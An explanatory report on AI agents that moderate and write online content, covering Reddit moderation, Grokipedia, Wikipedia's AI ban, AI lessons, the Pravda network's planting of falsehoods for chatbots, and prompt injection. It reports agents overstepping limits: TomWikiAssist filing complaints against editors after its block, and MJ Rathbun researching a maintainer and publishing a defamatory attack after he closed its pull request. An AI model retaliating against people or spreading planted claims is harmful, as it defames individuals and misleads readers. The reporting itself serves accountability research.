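# AI agents that moderate communities and write their content: manipulation, misinformation and accountability

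## What these agents do and who stands behind them

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools and a memory, so it can take many steps, such as reading a forum, publishing a comment or deleting one, without a person directing each step. In online communities, these agents write encyclopedia articles, lessons, posts and comments. They also moderate content, which means deciding which posts and accounts a site keeps, labels, hides or removes. And they help resolve conflicts, for instance by reading what each side has written and drafting a statement both might accept.

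The word "agent" is older than language models. *Reckoning with AI Agents*, a report by Simon, Ross Arguedas and Eggert on a 2025 symposium at Oxford, describes a spectrum from a thermostat, which reacts to a single measurement, to a self-driving car. An agent acts on its surroundings and then responds to what has changed, whereas a plain chatbot answers when someone asks it something.

### From language model to agent

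A language model on its own only produces text. Ordinary software around it turns some of that text into actions, and a person provides everything else the agent needs.

The operator is the person or organisation that sets up the agent, gives it instructions and accounts, and keeps it running. The operator writes the instructions (such as "answer open questions on this cooking forum") and often a persona file, which describes in plain text who the agent is and how it should behave. OpenClaw, an open-source program for running agents, lets the agent edit its own persona file. An agent's memory usually consists of text notes that the software saves at the end of one session and adds to the prompt at the start of the next.

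Tools are functions that the model can request by name, such as "search the web" or "publish comment". Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, sorts them into tools that read data, tools that analyse it and tools that change something outside the agent. An agent's tools limit what it can do, so an agent without a publishing tool can draft a defamatory comment but cannot post it.

The remaining part is a trigger that starts the agent. A timer can do this every half hour, whether or not anyone is at the keyboard (a scheduled wake-up), or the software can do it whenever a new post arrives.

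### One post, from both ends

Suppose an operator puts an agent on a cooking forum with the persona of a retired chef. At two in the afternoon, a timer starts the software, which combines the instructions, persona file, saved notes and list of tools into one prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns a request for the tool that lists new posts. The software runs the tool and adds the result to the prompt. In one of the posts, a member asks how long home-made garlic oil keeps. The model then returns a request to publish a reply saying that it keeps for about a month in the cupboard. The forum publishes the reply under the chef's name. The model writes a note for its memory ("answered garlic oil question, check for replies"), and the software stops until half past two.

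Nothing in the process checked the advice, which is wrong and dangerous because garlic in oil at room temperature can grow the bacteria that cause botulism.

The reply now triggers the forum's moderating agent, whose prompt contains a role, a rule and the post. The prompt can be very short. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026), a test on posts from the social network Bluesky, includes the brief behind one of its prompts: the role of social media moderator, Bluesky's one-sentence definition of rudeness, and two permitted answers, yes or no. On the cooking forum, the rule might be "no unsafe food advice". The software removes the reply if the model returns "yes" and leaves it up if the model returns "no". After a removal, an agent with more tools might also message the author or look through the account's earlier posts.

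Answering "no" would be a missed violation, which means the moderator leaves up a post that breaks the rules. That mistake is easy to make here because the reply is polite and only someone who knows about botulism would object to it. The opposite mistake is a wrongful removal, which means the moderator takes down a post or account that broke no rule.

### Keyword filters and volunteers

Moderation was partly automatic long before language models could do it. Volunteers moderate the thousands of topical communities (subreddits) on Reddit, a discussion site. One volunteer, Chad Birch, wrote a program called AutoModerator, or Automod, to help him moderate r/gaming. Reddit adopted it across the site in 2015, according to MIT Technology Review's *Reddit’s automoderator is the future of the internet, and deeply imperfect* (2019). Moderators give Automod words or patterns to look for and an action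 to take when it finds one. Discord, a chat service, has a similar filter that can block a message, alert the moderators or temporarily suspend the sender.

A keyword filter flags every listed word, whatever the context. In 2016, it could remove a post that quoted Donald Trump's remark about grabbing women's genitals in order to discuss it. For *Human-Machine Collaboration for Content Regulation* (2019), Jhaver, Birman and colleagues studied Automod by working as Reddit moderators for over a year and interviewing 16 moderators. Jhaver told MIT Technology Review that such removals frustrate users, who then have to ask a person to restore the post. A language model can instead take the rule itself as input. Android Authority describes a newer Reddit system that checks whether a post matches the intent of a rule, while moderators still write the rules and decide what happens when someone breaks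 one.

Older tools still do a great deal of work. Automod has posted more than 600 million comments since July 2015, and *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem* (Sun, Gaskin and colleagues, 2026) found it about ten times as active as all the other bots in its data combined. *All That's Happening behind the Scenes* (Li, Hecht and Chancellor, 2022) used moderation logs from 126 subreddits, mostly from 2020 and 2021, and attributed 73% of about 25,800 daily actions to bots. The bots removed about 4,500 comments a day and approved 43, while human moderators removed about 1,500 and approved about 1,000.

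Many of those approvals probably reversed a filter's removals. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) examined 4.3 million log entries from 24 subreddits, all from before ChatGPT, and found that moderators contradicted one another in about one case in seven. In one example, a word filter removed a comment, a moderator restored it, and another moderator disagreed and removed it again. When a bot acted first and a person last, 93% of the sequences began with the bot removing something and ended with the person approving it. This is not Automod's error rate, because a dispute only arises when somebody looks a second time, and the communities were mostly political ones that had chosen to publish their logs. The disagreements between moderators still give a baseline for judging AI moderators, because they show that human teams are inconsistent too. The language models tested in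 the study did worse on the disputed cases than on the undisputed ones.

### How closely a person watches

The operator of the chef agent could approve each action in advance, reading the garlic reply before it goes out. The operator could also let the agent publish at once and review its replies afterwards, from a log or after a complaint. Or nobody might review them, in which case the garlic reply stands until an outsider notices it. Moderation agents can be supervised in the same three ways, though later review often takes the form of an appeal by the author of a removed post.

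Stein points out that an agent's autonomy depends on how someone configures it, not on which tools it has. Voice assistants such as Siri ask the user for input at most steps, while an operator can set Claude Code, a programming agent, to carry out a long series of steps from a single prompt. Participants at the Oxford symposium saw a trade-off between autonomy and human oversight. Much of an agent's usefulness comes from its autonomy, and Simon and colleagues report the view that rigidly requiring human approval often defeats the purpose of having an agent. For example, an operator who wants a thousand comments a day will not want to read every draft.

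### Who could answer for it

Say a reader follows the chef's advice and falls ill. Several parties had a hand in it.

- The *developer* trained the underlying language model, and so influenced how often it produces false advice about food. It may have no idea that the model is on a cooking forum, particularly if it released the model for anyone to download.
- The *maker of the agent software* chose the defaults, such as whether publishing needs approval and whether the agent may edit its persona file.
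- The *operator* picked the forum, the persona and the level of supervision. Often only the operator knows that the chef is an agent at all.
- The *platform*, the site on which the agent posts or moderates, let the account in and displayed the reply. A platform that runs its own moderating agent is also that agent's operator.
- The *person harmed* is the reader here. In a wrongful removal it is the author of the post.

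Outsiders can also interfere by hiding instructions in a web page or post in the hope that an agent will read and follow them, a technique known as prompt injection. Stein notes that an agent is more exposed to this when it reads the open web, and that it can carry out the hidden instructions only if it has tools to act.

The law places different duties on these parties, but the sick reader has a more basic problem because all he has is an account name. Attribution means establishing which agent wrote or removed something, and which person or organisation ran that agent. Disclosure means telling readers or users that they are dealing with an AI. A forum can have disclosure without attribution. For example, an "AI" label on the chef's profile would warn the reader but leave the operator anonymous.

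### Four harms

*Deliberate manipulation* requires somebody who means to mislead or steer people, while *unintended falsehood* does not. Manipulation is an influence operation when it is organised and the people behind it hide who they are. The garlic reply, as described above, is an unintended falsehood, but it would be manipulation if the operator had known the advice was false and wanted it to spread. Since nobody can tell which it was from the text alone, any claim of manipulation needs evidence about the operator.

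*Inconsistent enforcement* means that similar posts are treated differently, through wrongful removals, missed violations or both. Trying to detect AI text has become one source of it. Sarah Gilbert moderates AskHistorians, a subreddit where experts answer history questions. In *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now* (Gilbert, 2026), she admits that her team has sometimes mistaken real people for bots and banned them. She writes that people who are learning English and people with disabilities are often the ones falsely accused of using AI.

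The last harm is that *nobody answers* for what happened. It can add to any of the other harms when nobody can trace who was responsible, or when each party can point to another that had more control.

Stein also describes structural risks, which arise when many agents act at once. For example, if agents edited encyclopedias and other pages at scale, what people read might become less diverse. Stein considers these risks mostly theoretical so far.

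### How much of the web AI writes

The best current estimate is that about 24% of web pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026. It comes from Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, who sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, an open archive of the public web, in snapshots from 2019 onwards. They ran the pages through detectors, programs that look for statistical traces of AI writing, and then corrected for the detectors' mistakes. In its simplest form the correction works like this. Let $\theta$ be the true share of AI pages, $s$ the share of AI pages that the detector catches, and $a$ the share of human pages that it flags by mistake. The detector will then flag a share $f = \theta s + (1-\theta)a$ of all pages, which gives

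$$\theta = \frac{f-a}{s-a}.$$

If a detector flags 20% of pages, catches 72% of AI text and wrongly flags 4.5% of human text, about 23% of the pages are actually AI text. The team estimated the false-alarm rate, $a$, using pages from before 2022, when almost any flag had to be wrong. They estimated the detection rate, $s$, using collections of text of known origin. Their full model lets the error rates vary and uses separate figures for English and other languages.

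The share varied widely by language and domain. It was 33% for English-only pages and 17% for pages with no English. It was close to 30% on .com addresses and about 6% on .gov and .edu.

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, got a much lower figure for English, 10% in July 2026, from the same archive and with one of the same detectors. They did not correct for the detector's errors. Correcting for them with the formula above, using the roughly 1% of pages that the detector flagged before ChatGPT existed, would raise their figure only to about 13%, so most of the gap must have another cause. The two teams set the detector's cutoff differently, and Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of text. These differences may explain much of the gap. Anyone quoting a single percentage for "the internet" should probably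 mention that two careful teams differ by a factor of three on English pages.

Signs of AI are more common on newer pages. Bestvater and colleagues found them in 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, though only 10 to 15% of pages carry a date, according to the methodology published by their employer, Pew Research Center. The marketing agency Graphite ran 55,400 English-language articles through three detectors and classed about half of recent ones as mainly AI-generated, a share that has barely moved since early 2025, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026). Visokay and colleagues see growth speeding up over the same period. Both findings can be right because Graphite counts new articles, and if half of new pages are AI-written, the share among all pages keeps rising.

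Much less is known about forums and social media, where most posts are too short for detectors or sit behind a login. Gilbert cites rates of around 5% for Reddit and Wikipedia and up to 40% for LinkedIn, but the Wikipedia figure is from 2024. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) compared 223,775 comments across 149 subreddits and found that machine-like text had grown no faster in communities where people seek information than in others. This comparison would not detect an equal rise in both groups.

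None of these studies counts agents. A detector cannot distinguish a comment that an agent posted by itself from one that a person asked a chatbot to draft and then pasted in. The closest to a count is Stein's survey of 177,436 publicly available tools built for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to other software. Tools that change something outside the agent rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Stein estimated use from downloads, which do not show whether an agent ever called the tool, and software development accounted for 90% of those downloads. The survey suggests that agents are acting more, but how many of them post on forums is unknown.

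## Grokipedia and machine-written reference and teaching material

Grokipedia is an online encyclopedia that a language model writes, fact-checks and corrects. xAI, the AI company Elon Musk founded, now part of SpaceX, launched it on 27 October 2025 as a rival to Wikipedia, which Musk considers too liberal and has called "Wokepedia". It had about 885,000 articles at launch. By March 2026 it had 6,092,140, according to the blog Contrapositive Diary, and in August its front page still listed over six million. English Wikipedia has roughly seven million.

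xAI trained the model that writes Grokipedia, runs it as an agent and owns the site, so it is developer, operator and platform at once. This makes it easy to find out who runs the agent, which was hard in the case of the retired chef on the cooking forum. It is much harder for outsiders to learn how the model selects an article's content.

### How an article gets written and changed

*Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (Adair, 2026) reports Musk's statement that, to create Grokipedia, programmers told xAI's language model, Grok, to go through Wikipedia's million most popular articles and add, change and delete material. Wikipedia's licence allows this as long as the copy gives credit. At launch, some articles carried a notice that Grok had adapted them from Wikipedia, with a log of its changes. The others had no notice, and Grok had heavily rewritten many of them.

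Readers cannot edit Grokipedia articles directly. Those who log in can highlight a passage, propose a change and give sources, and Grok then approves or rejects the proposal. In the first months, the median wait for a decision was about three minutes. In *Fixing Grokipedia's Fake News* (2026), the journalist Charlie Savage reports that his own entry cited critical articles that did not exist. A volunteer who calls herself Virginia Belmont and had submitted more than 100 changes told him that correcting an entry means citing sources and trying to persuade the model.

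Grok also proposes changes itself, apparently in response to trending topics on X, Musk's social network. *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026), a Columbia Journalism Review article using data from Columbia University's Tow Center, reports that these proposals overtook human ones in December 2025 and came to make up more than three-quarters of the total. Grok approved about two-thirds of its own proposals, a slightly lower share than the 70% of human proposals it approved. In one case it proposed adding that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic congresswoman, had refused an interview with a Fox News host, and then rejected the addition as too minor. In another, it proposed adding to Musk's entry that the files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein had never mentioned Musk. The day before, the US government had released a batch of those files that mentioned him several times.

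Grokipedia stopped reviewing proposed edits on 24 April 2026. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, first noticed proposals that had been waiting for more than six weeks. To test whether the model was avoiding delicate subjects, they submitted a plain fact, that SpaceX had gone public in June, but this proposal also went unreviewed. They then checked 225,496 proposals on 34,519 pages and found no approvals or rejections from the previous three months. About 13,000 proposals were waiting. They also compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after 24 April and found that none of the articles had changed.

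The public log had also become unreliable. A mass rewrite in March seems to have broken the links between old proposals and the passages they referred to, and the site then relabelled many approved changes as "rejected". On the entry for the actress Prunella Scales, nine of ten approved changes now appear as rejected, although the article seems to include them.

The site began updating again in late September 2026 and moved to version 0.3. During the five months without updates, a person with a false biography could not get it corrected through the site, which left only outside remedies such as a defamation claim. Thirteen very active volunteers, who had together submitted nearly 40,000 proposals, could not get changes made either.

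### Copied text and weaker sources

Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, compared 883,858 launch articles, nearly the whole site, with their Wikipedia counterparts. They cut each article into overlapping chunks of 250 tokens (words or pieces of words) and used a small language model to turn each chunk into a list of numbers, or vector, that represents its meaning. The similarity of two chunks with vectors $u$ and $v$ is then

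$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. The 56% of articles with a Wikipedia notice had an average similarity of 0.90, and the rest had 0.77. The second figure does not mean that Grok copied 77% of the text, since two people writing separately about the same power station would also produce similar vectors. But some articles without a notice were plain copies. The entry on the Mejia Thermal Power Station in India even reproduced a slip from Wikipedia, "Commissioned on 1996", without giving credit.

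Triedman and Mantzarlis judged the sources using a list of about 880 websites that Wikipedia's editors have often argued over and have rated. Most citations in each encyclopedia go to sites that are not on the list.

| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to "generally reliable" sites | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to "generally unreliable" sites | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Citations to blacklisted sites | 0.04% | 0.1% |
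| Articles citing at least one blacklisted site | 0.6% | 5.5% |

The difference in the last row is the most striking, partly because Grokipedia's articles were longer and cited about twice as many sources, which gave them more chances to include a bad one. The rate per citation was still almost four times as high. Grokipedia's citations included 42 to Stormfront, a neo-Nazi forum, and 34 to InfoWars, a conspiracy site, neither of which Wikipedia cites.

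A separate set of reliability scores, which combines the ratings of several outside experts, gave a similar result to Wikipedia's own list. This second check is useful because Wikipedia's list could fairly be said to favour Wikipedia, and Triedman works part-time as a contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise, which is affiliated with Wikipedia. Sites with good scores received 27.4% of Wikipedia's citations and 21.3% of Grokipedia's. The worst sites received only 0.03% of Grokipedia's citations, but that was three times their share on Wikipedia. Grok also drew more on scholarship, with academic sites making up 19 of its top 100 sources, against two of Wikipedia's, whose rules favour secondary sources such as newspapers.

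Grokipedia's weak sources are concentrated in articles on disputed subjects. DiResta writes in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* that Mantzarlis found 85.3% of Grokipedia's articles on controversial topics cited a "generally unreliable" site, compared with 53% on Wikipedia. In Indicator, a publication he co-founded, Mantzarlis writes that over half of Grokipedia's entries mostly follow Wikipedia, and that he is concerned about a smaller group, often on sensitive topics, that Grok has rewritten to push a particular narrative.

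All of these figures describe version 0.1. Version 0.2 came out in November 2025, and the average length of articles about politicians fell from about 15,500 words to 6,500. The number of bad sources per article has probably fallen too.

### Political slant

Two studies from 2026 examine the later version's articles on politicians. Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, asked four language models (Claude, DeepSeek, Mistral and Grok itself) to rate the Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles on 1,394 members of government from around the world. The five-point scale ran from "strongly biased against" to "strongly biased in favor". On average, the models rated 39% of the Grokipedia articles and 29.7% of the Wikipedia articles as biased. Every model rated Grokipedia as more biased, though the difference was smallest in Grok's ratings.

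The researchers then compared the ratings with experts' scores for each politician's party. Grokipedia's articles were more favorable to politicians from economically right-wing parties and less favorable to those from parties that support gay rights. Wikipedia's articles were somewhat more favorable to politicians from parties that support gay rights. Party ideology explained 22% of the variation in the ratings of Grokipedia's articles and 6% for Wikipedia's.

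No human rated these articles, and the models' ratings varied widely. Claude rated 25% of articles neutral and DeepSeek 87%, so the 39% figure is close to meaningless as an absolute rate. The direction of the difference is more believable, because it was the same for four models with different leanings. Removing the researchers' Wikipedia-based definition of neutrality also changed few of the ratings in a test on 100 pairs.

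Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, used a different method on articles about 1,614 American politicians. For each sentence, a classifier estimated the probability that its author supports conservatives and, separately, the probability that its author supports liberals. An article's lean is its average conservative probability minus its average liberal probability. For example, Wikipedia reports that Mike DeWine, the Republican governor of Ohio, signed a law restricting abortion in 2019. Grokipedia's version of the sentence begins by calling him "a longstanding pro-life advocate", and the probability of a conservative author rises from almost zero to almost one.

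About nine in ten Republicans had a more conservative-sounding article on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia. Among Democrats it was about half, with no average change, which could look like favouritism towards one party. Koch and Posztos found a better explanation by bringing in $x$, a standard score of how conservatively each member of Congress has voted, which runs from about −1 (most liberal) to 1. The difference in lean between the two encyclopedias is roughly

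$$S = 0.067 + 0.227\,x.$$

The shift is zero at about $x=-0.3$. Democrats more liberal than that tend to have articles that sound further left on Grokipedia, while more centrist Democrats have articles that sound further right, and the two groups' shifts cancel out. The article on a Republican at $x=0.5$ shifts 0.18 to the right. Grokipedia therefore exaggerates politicians' differences in both directions and also has a modest tilt to the right.

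Koch and Posztos suggest that Grok may write about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters. This fits their data better than it fits Vlahos and colleagues' finding that socially liberal politicians are portrayed less favorably. But the two studies used different samples and addressed different questions. An article can sound liberal and still portray a liberal unfavorably. The classifier also cannot distinguish a sentence that takes a side from one that only describes somebody who does. A longer account of a senator's conservative record would therefore raise the score even if the writing were neutral, although the result held for pairs of articles of similar length.

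The evidence is mixed on whether Musk wanted Grokipedia to lean right. His stated aim was to correct a liberal bias, and CJR cites a New York Times analysis that found he had previously manipulated Grok's answers on particular subjects. Koch and Posztos compared articles on 27 Republicans in races where Musk's political fund had spent at least $100,000 with articles on 31 Republicans in similarly contested races without his money. The first group's articles did not lean further right than the second's by more than chance would explain, though the test could have missed a small effect. This is evidence against the idea that someone at xAI was editing entries to favor Musk's candidates, but it doesn't show much about the general instructions xAI gave the model.

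### Errors, and the case for the site

Bill Adair, who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, counted 32 errors in his 5,600-word Grokipedia entry, or about one every 175 words. He attributes only seven to the model making something up. His Wikipedia entry is 700 words long and contains no errors. A second Grokipedia entry merged him with a baseball coach of the same name who died in 2002, and credited him with 19 years in the minor leagues. In a piece titled *Grokipedia*, Larry Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia and now one of its critics, traces several errors in his own version 0.1 entry to bad sources that the model used uncritically. These are individual entries checked by the people they describe, so they show what kinds of mistakes occur but not how common they are across Grokipedia's six million articles.

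xAI has not said much in reply. Before the launch, Musk promised "a massive improvement over Wikipedia" in a post that Engadget's *X's Grokipedia is online after it briefly crashed out* reproduces. He later said that copying Wikipedia's articles was intentional, and that the site had a long way to go before it would be good enough for the name he has in mind for it, Encyclopedia Galactica. Several news organisations that asked xAI for comment received an automatic reply, "Legacy Media Lies".

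Others have made a better case for the site than xAI has. Adair thinks Grok is good at finding details in obscure parts of the web and can add balance. His Wikipedia entry has no criticism of his work, and Wikipedia's conflict-of-interest policy stops him from improving it himself. Contrapositive Diary praises an original article on a Chicago neighbourhood that is much more detailed than Wikipedia's but contains a mistake. DiResta and Robertson also say many entries are thorough and well organised, but they criticise the site's accountability because readers can't see how the model makes decisions or rely on the record of them.

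### Wikipedia's rules and TomWikiAssist

English Wikipedia, by contrast, has let editors nominate suspected AI-written articles for speedy deletion since August 2025, which skips the usual week of discussion. On 20 March 2026 the community banned the use of language models to generate or rewrite article content. According to Gizmodo, editors may still use a model to suggest copyedits to their own writing, provided that the model adds no text of its own, and to help with translation. Wikipedias in other languages set their own rules.

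Software helps enforce the ban. Since December 2025 a filter has checked new edits for signs of AI text, and since September 2026 another has checked for citations that came from a chatbot. That month English Wikipedia also began warning editors who paste in text with a chatbot's hidden formatting data, and the other language editions followed in October. These tools mostly catch careless editors, because anyone who knows about the hidden data can remove it.

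The best-known AI agent to come into conflict with Wikipedia's editors did so shortly before the ban. It began using the account TomWikiAssist in the first week of March 2026. Its operator was Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of the financial software company Covexent, according to IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026). Jacobs had told it to contribute to articles it found interesting, Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia’s AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026) reports. The agent wrote articles on subjects such as Constitutional AI, a method for training language models.

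A volunteer called SecretSpectre noticed the articles and asked the account about them, and the agent replied that it was an AI. Another volunteer, Ilyas Lebleu, then blocked it for breaking the rule against unregistered bots, according to ForkLog. That rule is much older than language models. Wikipedia has allowed bots since 2002, but each one needs approval and a human supervisor. Lebleu could therefore block the agent without showing that its articles were wrong or badly written.

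The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* reports that the agent published blog posts objecting to the block and filed a conduct complaint against human editors. In one post, quoted in 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*, the agent argued that its edits had cited verifiable sources. Jacobs said he might have suggested that it write about the episode, according to Particle.news' summary *Wikipedia Blocks AI Agent as Editors Enforce New Ban on LLM-Written Text*, so the posts may not be evidence of how the agent felt.

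The argument in the post deserves an answer, because an encyclopedia could in principle judge each edit on its merits. But an agent can produce an article in minutes, while a volunteer has to open every source to see whether it supports the text. The Wiki Education Foundation, which trains new contributors, found that AI text often failed this check. One Wikipedia reviewer described being "flooded non-stop with horrendous drafts". Approval in advance puts the burden on the operator instead, though it depends on some honesty. TomWikiAssist was an easy case because the agent admitted what it was when someone asked. An operator who had told it to deny this would have made the volunteers' job much harder.

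### Lessons written by AI

A reader who doubts an encyclopedia can check another, but a pupil usually gets only one lesson and often knows too little about the subject to doubt what is taught.

Google's Learn Your Way uses a language model to rewrite a textbook chapter for a pupil's school year and interests, and adds quizzes, slides and audio. *Towards an AI-Augmented Textbook* (2025), by Google's researchers, reports a trial in which 60 students aged 15 to 18 in the Chicago area studied a chapter on the adolescent brain, either in this form or in a standard digital reader. On a test a few days later, the Learn Your Way group averaged 78% and the other group 67%. That is a large gain for a single session, but the trial cannot show how much of it came from the rewriting and how much from the quizzes, which are well known to help people remember things. The model had a human-written chapter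 to work from, which should keep errors down.

The nearest evidence on error rates comes from tutoring. Google and Eedi, a British maths-learning company, ran a trial in 2025 with 165 pupils at five secondary schools. A model drafted replies to pupils' questions, and human tutors checked each draft before sending it. The tutors approved about 76% with little or no change, and only about 0.1% of 3,617 drafts contained a factual error. This is far better than Adair's entry because the replies were short, models are trained extensively on school maths, and almost nobody publishes propaganda about it. Both trials tested Google's own models, and neither shows what happens when nobody reviews the text.

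A learner can rework a calculation or search for a cited article without help, and such a search would have exposed the invented articles in Savage's entry. Framing is much harder to catch. Every fact in the sentence about DeWine may be correct, and a learner would need to read a second account to notice the difference in tone. Omissions leave nothing on the page to check. Mistakes in personalised lessons may never come up in class, because each pupil reads a different text.

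### Planted falsehoods and the Pravda network

Sometimes somebody has planted the falsehood in the model's sources. A model may learn a false claim during training if enough pages repeat it, or a system that searches the web before answering may retrieve a page containing the claim and use it. Planting a claim through search is quicker and takes fewer pages, especially on an obscure subject where little else turns up. A model that writes a lesson or an encyclopedia article from search results can pick up false claims either way.

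The Pravda network is the main suspected case of what researchers call "LLM grooming", publishing material mainly for software to read. It consists of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin channels in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles a year. Researchers suspect the sites are aimed at software because they have few human readers.

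In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. It tested ten chatbots on 15 of these claims, presenting each claim in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone who wanted to spread it. Of the 450 answers, 56 linked to an article from the network.

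Later that year, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues reported much lower figures in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. Across the four chatbots they tested, 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to a Pravda site, often while warning that the claim was disputed or unverified.

Chatbots cited the network at similar rates in the two tests, 12% and 8%. The results differ more in how often chatbots repeated a falsehood, but the tests also differed in ways that would produce such a gap. Two-thirds of NewsGuard's prompts assumed the false claim or asked for help in spreading it. Alyukov and colleagues also object that NewsGuard did not publish its prompts and counted some cautious answers as repetitions. NewsGuard's figure is best read as a measure of how chatbots respond when prompts push them towards a falsehood on subjects where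 the network has been active. Neither test measures how often ordinary questions get false answers. That rate must be far lower, because most people do not ask about these subjects.

A repeated claim does not prove that the network caused it either, since the same stories also circulate elsewhere. Alyukov and colleagues found that references to Pravda sites were concentrated in questions that reliable outlets had barely covered. They conclude that the sites turn up more because of these gaps, which they call data voids, than because the models have been successfully groomed. If they are right, learners who ask about obscure subjects are most at risk, and publishing accurate material on those subjects would help more than trying to scrub training data.

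AI-written reference works could fill such gaps, for better or worse. DiResta and Robertson cite a March 2026 count that found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in AI systems' answers, most often those of ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Wikipedia had about 25 million. Wikipedia's editors have deprecated Grokipedia as a source, partly because so much of it comes from Wikipedia that citing it could mean Wikipedia citing itself.

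## The agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer

In February 2026, an agent named MJ Rathbun looked into the past of Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who had turned down its code, and published an attack on his character. This went further than TomWikiAssist's response a month later, when Wikipedia's editors blocked that agent and it published blog posts objecting to the block. The fullest account of the attack is Shambaugh's series of four blog posts, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. He is not a neutral source, but readers can check much of what he writes against public activity records and the agent's own posts.

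### From a closed request to a public attack

Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. It is downloaded about 130 million times a month. The project keeps its code on GitHub, where anyone can propose a change by opening a pull request. A maintainer then merges the change into the project or closes the request. Poor AI-written submissions had been taking up the volunteers' time, so matplotlib required every new contribution to have a human behind it who could show that they understood the code.

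On 10 February 2026, the agent opened a pull request that replaced one way of joining arrays of numbers with a faster one in three files. It was responding to an issue (a public note about something that needs fixing) that Shambaugh had written. He had found the speed-up, measured it and described the solution, which he says took longer than making the change would have. He wanted to leave an easy first task for a new programmer, whom the maintainers could then help. That effort is wasted on an agent, so he closed the request.

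The agent responded by looking up Shambaugh's earlier contributions with GitHub's command-line tool and searching the web for information about him. It then published a post of about 1,100 words on its blog, titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", and linked to it beneath the closed request. In the post, the agent claimed that he felt threatened by an AI that could do his work and that he was protecting "his little fiefdom", and it presented invented details as facts.

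Its main evidence was that Matplotlib had merged a 25% speed-up by Shambaugh, but he had closed the agent's 36% speed-up. The agent had not measured that 36% itself. The opening of its pull request, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *PR #31132*, takes the figure from Shambaugh's benchmarks in the issue. The maintainers later decided that the gain was too fragile and varied too much between machines to be worth having, so they would not have merged the change from anyone.

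A second post, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), reads like a work log. By its account, the episode took two hours from submission to "full-on public battle". It lists the commands the agent ran, some of them under the label "Research the target", and files the attack under "Counterattack". One of the lessons is "Research is weaponizable". The next steps include watching whether Shambaugh responds and collecting future incidents "to build a case for AI contributor rights". The post also includes notes on ordinary technical trouble, such as a wrong link that the agent had to delete and post again.

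The agent then apologized in another post, whose text is preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned*. It described its response as "personal and unfair" and wrote that it should have asked for clarification. But the attack stayed online, and the agent kept submitting code to other projects.

Shambaugh later reconstructed the agent's schedule from GitHub's public data, with help from a reader who had worked out how to extract the data. According to Shambaugh, the agent was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. It published the attack eight hours into that period and the apology before the period ended.

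### The persona file

MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, which calls its persona file SOUL.md. According to *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), OpenClaw inserts this file into the model's prompt at every turn, along with separate files of operating instructions and notes about the user. The agent can rewrite all of these files.

OpenClaw's standard persona file already encourages independence. It includes the line "You're becoming someone", advice to "have opinions" and "be resourceful before asking", and an invitation for the agent to update the file as it learns who it is. The version that Rathbun's operator later published, which Shambaugh reproduces in full, is much more combative. It opens by describing the agent as important and "a scientific programming God".

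Several of its lines fit what the agent did. "Don't stand down" tells the agent not to let "humans or AI bully or intimidate you", and a model following that line could easily treat a closed pull request as bullying. The advice to search for things before asking anyone fits the agent's research into Shambaugh's history. An instruction to stop hedging and "commit to a take" would encourage a one-sided article, "Call things out" would encourage naming its target, and "Champion Free Speech" would encourage publishing it. These links are plausible guesses. Showing that a particular line caused the attack would require running the agent many times with and without that line.

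The same file also contained a rule that seemed to forbid the attack. Under the heading "The Only Real Rule", the agent was instructed "Don't be an asshole" and not to leak private information, but everything else was fair game. The rule made no difference because a persona file is only text in the prompt. The surrounding lines also influence what the agent does, and nothing in the software stops an action that breaks the rule.

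Getting a language model to misbehave often takes a jailbreak, a prompt built to get round the model's safety training. Shambaugh found no sign of one in the file, only plain English. He writes that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to produce such an article for someone who asked on their websites, but an agent can produce one without anyone asking for it. Looking up a contributor's record and comparing two speed-ups are both normal on GitHub, and the operator had told the agent to blog about its work. The agent had permission to take each step, and no person had to approve the article before the agent published it.

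### What the operator did

The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February, calling the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator's conditional apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize."

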